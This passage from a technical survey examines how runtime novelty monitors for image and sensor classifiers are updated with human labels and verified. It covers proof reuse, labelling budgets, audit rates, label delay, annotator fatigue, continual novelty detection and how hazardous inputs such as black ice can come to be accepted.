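| Weights of the last layer | 11.4 s | 0.12 s | 94.4% | 93.7% |

Less than 100% of inputs were verified because the verifier's results were inconclusive for some branches. A monitor that relied on these proofs would have to keep flagging inputs from those branches. For the growing input range, verifying larger branches in advance caused the incomplete coverage. Without that technique, the check took 1.4 seconds and covered all inputs.

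The savings were smaller for images. When a picture grew darker step by step, reusing branches only cut the time from 64 to 37 seconds. The other techniques for changing inputs require a branch that has already passed, and the classifier violated the property on some branches. In general, the faster the inputs changed, the less time the verifier could save.

### How large a network these methods can handle

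Later researchers have stored more detail from the old proof, but their test networks are still small. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) keep the tree of cases into which a verifier split the original problem, and start from it when verifying a slightly altered network. On networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons, this made verification 2.4 times as fast on average. The benefit depends on the two networks being very similar. When the researchers changed every weight at random by up to 2%, reuse saved time on all five networks they tested. At 10%, four of the five took longer to verify than from scratch.

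In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of tree but first examine the cases most likely to contain a violation. In tests on 15 altered networks of 512 to 6,756 neurons, their method was much faster than the earlier one when the network was unsafe, and about equally fast when it was safe. It would therefore speed up the rejection of a proposed monitor update more than the approval of one.

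Some stored results can't be reused when the region grows. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has ruled out. They prove that these combinations remain impossible when the input set shrinks, but a larger set may make them possible. Cheng and Yan observed the same problem with some of the shortcuts exact solvers use. Engineers could still reuse such results if they try the largest enlargement first and then have to settle for a smaller one.

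Elsaleh and colleagues' results also show how hard exact verification remains. For 1,000 handwritten digits, they tried to find how much each image can change before a network of 512 neurons might change its answer. The verifier finished 185 of the digits within the time limit with reuse and 160 without it.

The closest successor to Cheng and Yan's stored sets comes from Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They tested networks of 1,400 to 8,448 neurons on many small regions around the same image. Stored sets made verification at best 2.1 times as fast, but when few new regions fell inside a stored set, checking for matches made it up to 14% slower. Regions matched more often at later layers, and generally more often in networks trained to be provably robust. The researchers found no matches for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10.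 To avoid the slowdown, they try 200 sample problems first and abandon the stored sets if too few match.

None of these networks has more than 10,000 neurons, so for a large image network, re-verification is realistic only for the layers after the monitored one. That may be enough. In many classifiers, a single linear layer follows the feature layer, and engineers can calculate the exact range of each output over a box by setting each neuron to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its weight. A new proof takes almost no time, so they don't need to reuse an old one. The harder problem, which Cheng, Huang and colleagues met at Audi, is that a box can be too loose for engineers to prove anything useful about it.

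### Propose, check, then deploy

A monitor that supports a proof should therefore wait for verification before absorbing a newly labeled input. The system can calculate the enlarged region and keep the old one in force while a verifier checks the new one. The monitor adopts the enlarged region only if the proof succeeds. Cheng and Yan do not state this rule, but it follows from their definition of the problem, in which safety for the enlarged region is still to be shown. Wei and Liu come closer to stating it, since they require verification before an output is used.

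The proof and the label cannot replace each other. The proof might show that a car never steers to the far left for any vector in the enlarged region, but it cannot show that a foreign object will produce a vector outside that region. A correct label applies to only a single input.

The verifier can also fail to reach an answer, because it runs out of time or its estimates are too rough. Engineers then have to keep the old region, but they can propose a smaller change, such as a separate small box around the new vectors. If the verifier finds a vector with an unsafe output, they can also look for a tighter description of the region that excludes that vector, as the limits on neighbouring neurons did for Audi's network.

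The best argument for the faster methods in the earlier sections is that waiting for a proof prolongs false alarms. Until the proof succeeds, the system keeps flagging the dog in a raincoat, even though a person has already confirmed that it is a dog. If the property is true but the verifier can't prove it, the false alarms never stop. A car that slows down for each one may create a new danger.

Engineers can avoid part of the wait by verifying a larger region than the monitor accepts, as Wei and Liu do with their branches. For example, the monitor might accept values up to 0.6 for a neuron while the proof covers values up to 0.8. If a person confirms a prediction made when the neuron's value was 0.65, the monitor can extend its range to include that value immediately. Only an extension beyond 0.8 has to wait for a new proof. However, enlarging the verified region makes it harder to prove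 that all of it is safe.

An operator can also separate the request for a label from the safety response. Once a person has labelled several dogs in raincoats, the system can stop asking about similar inputs, while the car keeps driving as cautiously as it would for any input the proof doesn't cover. This reduces the labelling work, but passengers still travel more slowly until the verifier has finished.

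## How often to ask for a label, and about which inputs

A safety proof can determine whether a monitor may incorporate a labelled input, but not which inputs a person should label. The other three approaches choose these inputs differently. Active monitoring requests labels only for flagged inputs. CONCLAD uses most of its small labelling budget on ambiguous inputs, whose scores are close to the threshold. The two human-feedback methods request a label for every flagged input and for a random share of the accepted ones.

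Labeling flagged inputs reveals false alarms and new classes, but only labeling accepted inputs can reveal misses. The best way to divide labels between the two groups therefore depends partly on whether false alarms or misses do more harm.

### False alarms against misses

Kueffner and colleagues prefer a monitor with few false alarms, even though it may overlook novel inputs and learn new classes more slowly. They base this preference on experience and do not estimate how much harm either error does. Vishwakarma and colleagues, by contrast, call it "more catastrophic" to accept a foreign input than to flag a familiar one. Yamada and colleagues give the example of cancer, where a false detection may only lead to further tests but a missed case can be fatal.

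Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated overlapping scores for known and foreign inputs. With those scores, if 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs produces 400 false alarms and about 220 misses. A stricter threshold that limits the miss rate to 5% produces about 870 false alarms and 100 misses, which is about four more false alarms for each miss avoided. The stricter threshold is therefore worthwhile if a miss does at least four times as much harm as a false alarm.

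If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are foreign, the same change avoids about six misses and adds about 580 false alarms. To justify the change, a miss would have to be about a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be true when the miss is an undetected cancer, but probably not when a robot mistakes a kettle for a vase.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on who handles the warning. A doctor has to examine a flagged scan anyway, so labeling it takes no extra work. The owner of a household robot, however, gains little from confirming again that the robot has correctly identified a chair.

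### How many labels active monitoring used

Kueffner and colleagues gave each monitor a budget of 5% of the training images, or 10% for EMNIST. This came to 3,000 labels each for the handwritten digits and the clothing, 2,500 for CIFAR-10, 1,960 for the traffic signs and 11,280 for EMNIST. The distance monitor requested labels often at first and less often as it learned more classes. It made the fewest requests on every collection except the traffic signs.

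The other monitors could not adjust their boundaries, and some of them, particularly the one that used the network's confidence score, requested labels more often over time. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that the network is less confident about classes it has recently learned. If so, the confidence-based monitor would keep requesting labels for a new class even when the network classifies it correctly.

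A falling request rate can have a good or a bad cause. About half of the images were novel at the start, and fewer remained novel as the system learned their classes, so even a perfect monitor would have requested labels less often. But the distance monitor also raises its thresholds, and if they are too high, it requests few labels because it accepts inputs it should flag. Kueffner and colleagues did not report how many novel images the monitors accepted in these runs, so we can't tell from the request rates how much each cause contributed.

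A monitor that flagged every input would learn new classes fastest, because only flagged images count towards the labels that a class needs (300 on MNIST). Flagging fewer inputs can save labels. If the ten digits are equally common, a monitor that flags everything has enough examples of every digit after about 3,000 images, but has used its whole budget of 3,000 labels. A perfect monitor, which flags only the five novel digits, also needs about 3,000 images but only 1,500 labels. A monitor that flags 60% of the novel images and nothing else still needs 1,500 labels, but has to wait for 5,000 images.

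At the opposite extreme, the random monitor flagged 5% of the images, so it would need about 60,000 of them to collect 300 labels per digit. It learned only one of the five new digits. None of the other monitors was clearly the fastest. They often learned new classes at about the same time, which Kueffner and colleagues attribute to novel images being spread evenly through the stream.

### Labels for ambiguous inputs

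CONCLAD uses far fewer human labels because it supplements them with pseudo-labels. In the main experiments, Rios and colleagues allowed human labels for 0.625% of the unlabelled images in two collections and 1.25% in the other two. They also tested budgets of up to 5%.

One experiment tested whether the choice of images matters by comparing the usual method with three alternatives. The first requested labels for the images that seemed most novel, and the second picked images at random. The third requested all its allotted labels at once instead of over several rounds. The table shows the percentage of the time that each version ranked a new image above an old one.

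| Use of the labels | ImageNet classes | Plants | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images (usual method) | 96.0 | 73.6 | 99.3 | 80.6 | – |
| Most novel images | 89.5 | 71.0 | 97.6 | 81.9 | 2.4 |
| Random images | 88.7 | 65.9 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 3.9 |
| Whole budget at once | 89.5 | 68.2 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 11.2 |

On average, ambiguous images were the best ones to label, but the benefit came mainly from two collections. Random selection scored more than seven points lower on the ImageNet classes and on the plants, but only 0.4 lower on the satellite images and 0.2 lower on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the most novel images were 1.3 points better than the ambiguous ones. Rios and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

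Requesting all the human labels at once caused the largest losses on the satellite images (18.8 points) and CIFAR-100 (14.2 points). Which images were labeled hardly mattered on these datasets. This version also assigned all its pseudo-labels in a single pass, so the loss cannot be attributed to the timing of the human labels alone.

CONCLAD's measure of ambiguity is symmetric about the threshold, so a person may also label some inputs that the detector would have accepted. These labels can reveal inputs from new classes that scored just below the threshold, but hardly ever ones that scored far below it. With a threshold of 1.2, an image that scores 1.25 has an ambiguity of 400. A fox that scores only 0.2 because it looks so much like a dog has an ambiguity of 1, and the labeling budget would almost certainly run out before a person saw it.

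### What audit labelling costs

Audit labelling can find such a fox because every accepted input has the same chance *p* of a check. Once the threshold has settled, the share of inputs that people have to label is

labelling rate = flagged share + *p* × accepted share

Suppose 20% of inputs are foreign, the monitor misses 5% of them, and it raises false alarms on 10% of the known inputs. It flags 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 27% of all inputs and accepts the other 73%. With the audit probability of 0.2 from the experiments, the labelling rate is 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 42%. Audits account for about 15 of these 42 percentage points, almost twice as many as false alarms. With an audit probability of 0.01, the labelling rate falls to about 28%.

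The formula agrees well with a simulation by Yamada and colleagues, who counted the labels for 100,000 inputs, 20% of them foreign. The estimates below use the error rates at the end of each run and add the 2,534 labels from the initial phase, in which people labelled every input.

| Audit probability | Labels according to the formula | Labels in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35,000 | 36,235 |
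| 0.1 | 37,900 | 39,257 |
| 0.2 | 44,800 | 46,229 |
| 0.4 | 58,600 | 59,535 |

The formula gives slightly low numbers, probably because the monitor flagged more inputs early on than it did at the end.

Fewer audits make the estimated miss rate less certain. In the earlier example, the monitor accepted 50 of 1,000 foreign inputs, and people labelled about ten of them with *p* = 0.2. With *p* = 0.01, there is a 60% chance that people label none of the 50, which makes the estimated miss rate zero. If they label one, it counts as 100 inputs and the estimate is 9.5%.

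The safety margin has to allow for these jumps. In the formula of Vishwakarma and colleagues, the factor *c* rises from about 1.25 to about 6.3, which more than doubles the margin's width. The system would need about five times as many labelled foreign inputs to be equally certain. The lower audit probability saves only a third of the labels per input, so the system would need more than three times as many labels in total.

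Rare audits also delay the discovery of new kinds of misses. Suppose a new type of scooter appears once in every 1,000 inputs, the monitor always accepts it as a bicycle, and a person audits each accepted input with probability *p*. On average, a person first labels one of these scooters after 5 appearances (5,000 inputs) if *p* = 0.2, and after 100 appearances (100,000 inputs) if *p* = 0.01.

Lowering *p* moderately may have little effect on the monitor's performance as long as the foreign inputs stay the same. In the simulation, where they did not change, lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the number of labels requested by about 10,000. The miss rate stayed below 5%, and the share of known inputs that the monitor accepted fell only from 87.4% to 86.8%. However, these runs used the tuned margin.

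### When labels arrive late

Experiments on learning from streams usually give the system the true label of each input before the next one arrives. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) describe this standard test in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, and *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) calls immediate labelling a strong assumption. Kueffner and colleagues expect that labelling in batches would only postpone the adaptation, but research on other learning systems suggests that delays can do more harm.

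In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a changing stream of photographs and withheld the labels for a fixed number of steps, each with 128 images. Without a delay, the network classified 20.2% of the images correctly. A delay of 10 steps reduced this to 15.8%, and a delay of 100 steps to 11.7%, so about half of the loss at 100 steps had already occurred by 10. More computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy, because the network was still learning from images that no longer resembled the current ones. Retraining the network on the old labelled images that looked most like the newest unlabelled ones worked better. These results are for a classifier, so the size of the effect on a monitor is unknown.

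When labels arrive late, a system keeps asking about similar inputs while it waits for the first answer, as Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) point out in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*. To prevent this, they give each pending input a provisional label based on its nearest labelled neighbours, with more weight on recent ones. This was more accurate than the best earlier method, but accuracy still fell as the delay grew. Repeated requests are less wasteful in active monitoring because it needs about 45 to 300 labels for each new class, depending on the image collection.

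Batches cause a different problem for active monitoring, because the final threshold can depend on the order of the labels. The formula moves a threshold towards the distance of the latest false alarm. When labels arrive immediately, that distance is always above the threshold, so the threshold can only rise. But suppose a newly learned class has a threshold of 1, and a batch contains two false alarms with distances of 1.8 and 1.2. For a new class, the formula closes almost the whole gap. If the system processes the 1.8 first, the threshold rises to about 1.8 and then falls to about 1.2. In the opposite order, it ends at about 1.8. To avoid this, an implementation would need to skip images that the new threshold already accepts.

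Castellani and colleagues also tested whether it helps to save labels for when the data change. After detecting a change, their system requested labels at four times the normal rate for about 143 steps and at half the normal rate for the next 857. This used the same number of labels as a constant rate but gave considerably higher accuracy. But the system has to detect the change without labels, because detectors that relied on errors among labelled inputs worked well only when people labelled more than a quarter of the inputs and answered within 200 steps. *DT-GOL* (2026) describes the same weakness. The data in these tests were mostly small sets of measurements, much simpler than the activation vectors of an image network.

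*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with random checks. The system monitors the network's activation vectors and confidence for changes, and requests more labels when the signs of change grow stronger. It chooses the inputs at random from a recent window, because its upper bound on the error rate is valid only if every input in the window is equally likely to be chosen. If the bound exceeds a set limit, the system stops using its own predictions and switches to a fallback, such as a person. The bound covers all wrong predictions, so it does not separately limit the miss rate for foreign inputs.

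### When people get tired

More labels help only if people keep labelling carefully. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana judge whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. Each labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets, or about 3,500 in total. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Each person's total was close to the MNIST budget in active monitoring, and less than a tenth of what people labelled in the simulation with *p* = 0.2.

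In later batches, the labellers also gave the same answer several times in a row more often, which suggests they were paying less attention. Working faster did not explain the decline. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps and coincided with university deadlines, so the study cannot separate the effect of the gaps from that of fatigue or competing work.

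Naming a kettle in a photo is easier than judging the tone of a tweet, so the decline may be smaller for images. But repetitive answers would be especially risky for a monitor with many false alarms. If 1% of inputs are foreign and the error rates are the same as in the calculation above, only about one label in 30 concerns a foreign input when *p* is 0.2. A person who has just confirmed 29 dogs in a row may well confirm a fox as a dog. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to people's mood and fatigue, but its tests used simulated labellers.

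### An equal test of all the strategies

No experiment has yet compared these strategies fairly. Kueffner and colleagues capped the number of labels, but their monitors used different numbers of labels within that cap, and the study measured warning precision, which does not count misses. Rios and colleagues gave their alternatives equal label budgets but measured only how well the detector ranks new images above old ones, which does not give the error rates at a particular threshold. Yamada and colleagues measured both the miss rate and the share of known inputs accepted, but did not keep the number of labels equal.

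A fair test would use the same network, the same starting monitor and the same stream for every strategy. With 60,000 images and a budget of 5%, each strategy would receive 3,000 labels, including any it needs before accepting its first input. The experimenters would know the true label of every image, so they could count all false alarms and misses even though each strategy received only its own labels.

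The human-feedback methods normally require a label for every flagged input, which would exceed the budget. They could instead use labels for a random share of the flagged inputs and weight each label accordingly, as they already do for accepted inputs. If the monitor flags 27% of the images and the budget is split equally between flagged and accepted images, people would label about 9% of the flagged images and 3% of the accepted ones. With 20% foreign inputs and a miss rate of 5%, these labels would uncover about 20 of the 600 misses.

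The experimenters should repeat the test with 1% foreign inputs, with delayed and incorrect labels, and with data that change partway through the stream. According to the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), strategies designed for stable data may do poorly when the data change. If one strategy had fewer false alarms and fewer misses under all these conditions, that would settle the dispute. If one had fewer false alarms and another fewer misses, operators would still have to decide which error is worse, but they would know how many extra false alarms to expect for each miss avoided.

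## How well new classes are learned during operation

Kueffner and colleagues tested the four monitors on five image collections. They measured warning precision and also counted the classes learned, because a system that asks people for labels should learn to recognise the classes they labelled. They presented the images in batches of 128, in a different order in each of the five runs. The table shows the highest number of classes that the network knew by the end of any run.

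| Image collection | Classes in total | Known at start | Distance | Box | Confidence score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 22 | 37 | 38 | 34 | 25 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 47 | 24 | 42 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

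The random monitor's results depend mostly on the label budget. On MNIST, the budget was only about 300 labels per digit, which is the number the system needs, so whether it learned a digit depended largely on chance. The budget was well above what the system needed on EMNIST (about 240 labels per class when it needed 120) and CIFAR-10 (250 when it needed 50). Random labelling was enough to learn every class in both, so learning all their classes is weak evidence that a monitor is good.

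The distance monitor had the highest warning precision on EMNIST (0.81), but it was the only monitor that did not learn all 47 classes. Warning precision does not count images of unlearned classes that a monitor accepts. Each class has 2,400 training images, so if the stream showed each image once and the budget did not run out, the monitor flagged fewer than 120 images of each class it failed to learn and accepted more than 95% of that class's images.

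On the traffic signs, the confidence score had the highest precision, but the monitor learned fewer new classes with it than with boxes or distance. Kueffner and colleagues attribute these results to the features that signs share, which make new signs easy to learn but hard to tell from known ones by distance. That would explain why distance had no advantage over boxes, but not why it did slightly worse, since both start from the same clusters. The rising thresholds may be one cause, because they let a class accept vectors outside its original boxes, including those of similar new signs.

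### Why warning precision falls as the network learns

Each class that the network learns makes novel images rarer, which lowers warning precision. The table assumes ten equally common digits, a network that makes no mistakes with the digits it knows, and a monitor that always flags 90% of novel images and 10% of familiar ones.

| Digits known | Share of novel images | Warning precision |
|---|---|---|
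| 5 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.86 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.69 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

In the experiments, precision tended to decline for all four monitors as the network learned. Kueffner and colleagues attribute this to the network's lower accuracy on new classes, but the shrinking share of novel images would cause a decline by itself. Averaging precision over a whole run therefore favours a monitor that learns slowly, because more novel images remain for it to detect.

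The network's own mistakes have the opposite effect, because a warning about a misclassified image is also justified. After learning the new CIFAR-10 classes, the network still misclassified 46% of the test images, so almost half of a random monitor's warnings would be justified even though no class was novel any more.

### Accuracy and run times

The next table compares the test accuracy of the adapted network with that of a network trained on all classes from the start. The last three columns give the average time in seconds for each kind of update on a laptop processor.

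| Image collection | Accuracy, all classes from the start | Accuracy, adapted network | Retrain network (s) | Rebuild monitor (s) | Adjust monitor (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.97 | 26 | 59 | 39 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 0.79 | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 257 | 2,477 | 40 |
| German traffic signs | 0.88 | 0.87 | 228 | 194 | 19 |
| Letters and digits | 0.86 | 0.71 | 360 | 347 | 82 |

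The adapted network was almost as accurate for digits and traffic signs, but much worse for photographs. Before adaptation, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 83% of images from its five original classes. Its overall accuracy after adaptation was 54%, which implies only 25% on the five new classes if its accuracy on the original ones stayed the same, and more if it fell. The system could start learning a CIFAR-10 class from 50 images, whereas ordinary training uses 5,000. For clothing, part of the loss is probably because the network never learned more than nine of the ten classes.

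In later work on CIFAR-10, Kaymak and colleagues also started with half the classes, and their stream contained only 50 images of each class. Their system classified 96.7% of the test images correctly, almost as many as the 97.0% for the same kind of classifier given all the labelled images at once. Much of the improvement over active monitoring comes from the choice of network. Their system takes its activation vectors from DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled images. With a smaller pre-trained network, it classified only 81.9% correctly.

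Detection remained harder than classification. Kaymak and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of warnings that were justified about equalled the share of novel images caught. The F-score, which combines the two, was 75.7% on CIFAR-10, so roughly a quarter of the warnings were false alarms and roughly a quarter of the novel images went undetected. On CIFAR-100, comparing inputs with classes that the system had only begun to learn raised the F-score from 74.5% to 79.7%. For example, the system had a further reason to flag a new image if it resembled the first few labelled foxes.

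The two systems also differ greatly in speed. In active monitoring, one round of retraining the network and rebuilding the monitor for CIFAR-10 takes about 46 minutes, during which a robot would have to stop or continue with the old monitor. Rebuilding takes 41 of those minutes, mainly because of kernel principal component analysis, a variant that can also describe curved patterns in the data. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that their system can run in real time because the updates average milliseconds per image, but the work is done in long blocks. Kaymak and colleagues' system never retrains the network, so it needs less than 15 milliseconds to check an input and update a class average.

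### Training the network to keep each class together

Active monitoring can still miss novel inputs when the vectors of a class are widely scattered, because the class's boxes are then large and novel inputs can easily fall inside them. A lower threshold would catch more of these inputs but would also flag unusual members of the class. In the 2023 paper, Kueffner and colleagues therefore retrain the network itself to pull the vectors of each class closer together. The training uses only known classes, so they don't need to know what the novel inputs will look like.

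They add a distance loss to the usual training objective. The distance loss of a training image is its distance to the nearest cluster of its own class, as the monitor measures it. The image of class B in the earlier example, which was 1.8 radii from its cluster, would have a distance loss of 1.8. If training reduced only this loss, the network would pack all the vectors together and forget how to tell the classes apart. The researchers therefore minimise a weighted sum:

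total loss = α × β × distance loss + (1 − α) × classification loss

The factor β puts the two losses on the same scale. It is the sum of the classification losses over the training set divided by the sum of the distance losses. If the classification losses average 0.1 and the distance losses average 0.5, β is 0.2.

The weight α depends on the network's current accuracy and on a floor that the user sets:

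α = 1 − 10^(−γ), where γ = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the accuracy is below the floor, γ is 0. With a floor of 0.90, the weights are as follows.

| Accuracy | γ | Weight of the distance loss (α) | Weight of the classification loss (1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

While the network is accurate, its training mostly tightens the classes, and it trains only on classification once accuracy has dropped to the floor. In one run on traffic signs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 95%, which reduced α, and then recovered within three passes through the training data. Accuracy can still fall below the floor, because α only changes after accuracy has dropped.

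The clusters move as the network changes, so the system rebuilds the monitor after each pass. Halfway through retraining, the researchers freeze the monitor to give the network a fixed target. The vectors kept moving together after this point and left some of the old boxes empty, so the finished network needs a new monitor.

Kueffner and colleagues first tested the retraining as part of active monitoring. Warning precision rose by only 0.01 for digits and clothing and stayed at 0.67 for traffic signs. However, the system learned 42 of the 43 traffic sign classes, compared with 37 without the distance loss and 38 with the box monitor. This comparison slightly favours the new method, since 42 is the best of seven runs and the other figures are the best of five.

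They also tested it offline, without labels or updates during operation. They trained networks on two classes, half the classes or all but one, and then added one or more unknown classes. They compared these networks with ordinary ones trained for the same number of passes. The distance loss made the monitor more accurate in almost all the tests, mainly when there were several unknown classes, and left the network's accuracy about the same. Most of the improvement came from catching more novel images. On MNIST, false alarms also became rarer. On the other collections, they sometimes became more common, but the increase was smaller than the gain in detection except in one clothing test. If novel inputs are rare, however, even a smaller increase in the false alarm rate can outweigh the gain.

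### Detecting the next new class

After a monitor has learned some new classes, it must still be able to detect others. Rios and colleagues tested this for CONCLAD by adding new classes in steps, for example five at a time on ImageNet, and measuring how often it ranked an image from a new class above one from an old class. The table compares CONCLAD with a version that learns only from human labels and with a classifier that assigns pseudo-labels based on entropy.

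| Method | ImageNet classes | Plants | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCLAD | 96.0% | 73.6% | 99.3% | 80.6% |
| CONCLAD without pseudo-labels | 77.2% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 64.1% |
| Entropy with pseudo-labels | 69.9% | 60.6% | 66.8% | 59.5% |

On all four collections, CONCLAD also did better than incDFM, which cannot tell several new classes apart. Removing pseudo-labels lowered CONCLAD's results by an average of 16.8 points. The results on the plants show that even the full method can do poorly when the classes are hard to tell apart.

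CONCLAD keeps its main network frozen. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) found that when the network itself keeps learning, detection can get worse with each new group of classes. The researchers used two learning sequences. The first split 200 ImageNet classes into ten stages of 20 classes, and the second moved through eight image collections, starting with flowers, indoor scenes and birds and ending with letters and house numbers. After each stage, they sorted the test images into three groups: images from learned classes that the network classified correctly, images from classes it had not yet learned, and "forgotten" images, which it had once classified correctly but now got wrong.

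The study compared four detectors: the network's confidence score, a variant called ODIN that slightly alters each image before scoring it, the Mahalanobis distance between activation vectors, and a separate network that models what familiar data look like. On the ImageNet sequence, the plain confidence score did best overall, although more complex detectors usually beat it on fixed networks. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse because it relied on class averages computed when the network learned each class, which became outdated as the network changed. The confidence score comes from the output layer, which changed with the rest of the network.

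How the network learned also affected detection. Without any protection against forgetting, the confidence score ranked correctly classified images from earlier stages above unknown ones only 64% of the time by the last evaluation. With two methods that limit forgetting, this figure rose to 75% and 77%. However, these methods made it harder to learn the newest classes, for which the figure fell from 80% to 74% and 77%. Aljundi and colleagues also tried using the output layer's weights as up-to-date class centres, which improved detection, but usually by less than two points.

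On the ImageNet sequence, the detectors could hardly distinguish forgotten images from unknown ones. This does little harm, because the network's prediction is wrong for both and a monitor should flag both. Confusing forgotten images with those the network still classifies correctly is more serious. With 50 stored images per class, the confidence score's lowest possible error rate in separating these two groups rose from 19.9% at the second stage to 29.5% at the last (guessing would give 50%).

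These results apply less directly to active monitoring, which stores old images and can rebuild its clusters after retraining. They support rebuilding all the clusters rather than adding regions only for the new classes. They also show the risk for systems that cannot store old images, for example because of privacy rules.

More recent methods for this harder case still miss many novel images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) kept a pre-trained network frozen and trained small added parts without storing old images. They found that detectors had more trouble separating novel images from classes learned long ago than from recent ones, so a single threshold would give more false alarms for the older classes. To correct this, they narrowed the range of values the classifier responds to for older classes, so that it reacts less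 to images that merely resemble them. They also compared each image with a learned summary of each earlier group of classes.

These changes lowered the average miss rate on 200 species of birds from 63.5% to 55.8%, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other unusual pictures of objects, the miss rate was between 40% and 44%. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) reports miss rates near or above 80% on the same collection for every detection score it compares. The two studies used different networks and class splits, so their figures are not directly comparable. But all of these miss rates are many times the 5% limit that Vishwakarma and colleagues used. Meeting that limit would require a stricter threshold, which would cause far more false alarms.

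### Adding events to a frozen network

The best results from few labels come from a system that monitors optical fibres. Bending or shaking a fibre changes the polarization of the light inside it (the direction in which the wave oscillates). Abdelli (2026), in *Continual Event Recognition for Autonomous Optical Network Monitoring*, trained a network to turn polarization measurements into vectors of 160 numbers, then froze it. Each known type of event has a prototype, which is the average of its vectors. If a new vector is not similar enough to any prototype, the system treats the event as possibly novel and requests an expert inspection or other evidence. Once people have labelled a few examples, the system stores the average of their vectors as a new prototype.

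Abdelli tested the system on a 2,600-kilometre fibre link, where robotic devices bent, shook, struck or lifted the fibre. The system recognised these four events with 99.82% accuracy. Abdelli then introduced vibrations from a fan, which were not in the network's training data, and the system flagged about 99.8% of them at a strict threshold. However, the fan measurements came from a different fibre setup, so the system may have reacted partly to the unfamiliar link. Abdelli also does not report how many known events this threshold would flag, so its usefulness in practice is unclear.

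After one labelled example of the fan, the system distinguished the five events with 91.6% accuracy. Three examples raised this to 93.3%, and with 20 or more it levelled off at about 93.8%. More labels could not restore the original accuracy. Forgetting of the older events could not explain the loss, because the network never changed.

Two simultaneous disturbances were much harder to recognise. A network trained only on single events recognised combinations with 5% accuracy without labelled examples, and below 26% with a few. In another test, Abdelli trained the network on three combinations and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy averaged about 71% without labelled examples and over 83% with a few. For bending combined with lifting, however, accuracy rose only from 42% with one labelled example to about 60% with 40.

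As with CONCLAD, extra labels help little when the frozen network's vectors do not already separate the classes. Only retraining the network can then separate them, but retraining may make it forget what it learned earlier and leave the monitor's regions outdated.

### Conditions that the tests do not cover

None of these tests used a rare class. In the MNIST experiment, each new digit made up about a tenth of the stream. If one input in 1,000 showed an electric scooter and the monitor flagged 80% of the scooters, active monitoring would need 375,000 inputs to collect 300 labels, and a system that needs 30 labels would need 37,500. A prototype built from three examples would be ready after 3,750 inputs, which makes such methods attractive for rare classes. But no one has shown that they keep false alarms low enough in a stream with so few inputs from new classes.

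The image experiments did not test labelling mistakes either, and each mistake has a larger effect when a class is learned from fewer examples. The new prototype is an average of its examples, so one wrong label among three contributes a third of it, while one among 300 has little effect.

The tests of active monitoring used small images, and the monitored layers had between 40 and 256 neurons. CONCLAD and the system by Kaymak and colleagues use larger networks but keep them frozen. It is therefore unclear how well active monitoring would work if a large network had to retrain repeatedly during operation. The fibre experiment involved a physical system, but the robotic devices produced chosen events under controlled conditions. Kueffner and colleagues leave tests on robots to future work.

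Finally, in most of these tests, only a new class counts as novelty. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that also includes changes in the style of objects, in how often each class appears, and in imaging conditions. A system has to detect the change, identify its type and adapt to it. Learning a new class would be the wrong response to a dirty camera lens, because the objects are still the same. In the benchmark's first tests, an established method that protects the network's most important weights during retraining produced "somewhat disappointing" improvements and required far too much computation.

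## How hazardous inputs can enter the known region

Updates that remove false alarms or teach a monitor a new class can also make it accept inputs that it should keep flagging. This matters most for hazardous inputs, where the system could cause harm by acting on the network's prediction. Suppose a car's network classifies road surfaces in images as dry, wet or snowy. Black ice is a novel class that the network usually classifies as wet, so the car brakes as it would on a wet road and may skid. The monitor can come to accept images of ice in four ways. Experiments have demonstrated some of them, and the others follow from how the methods work.

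### Hazards that the monitor already accepts

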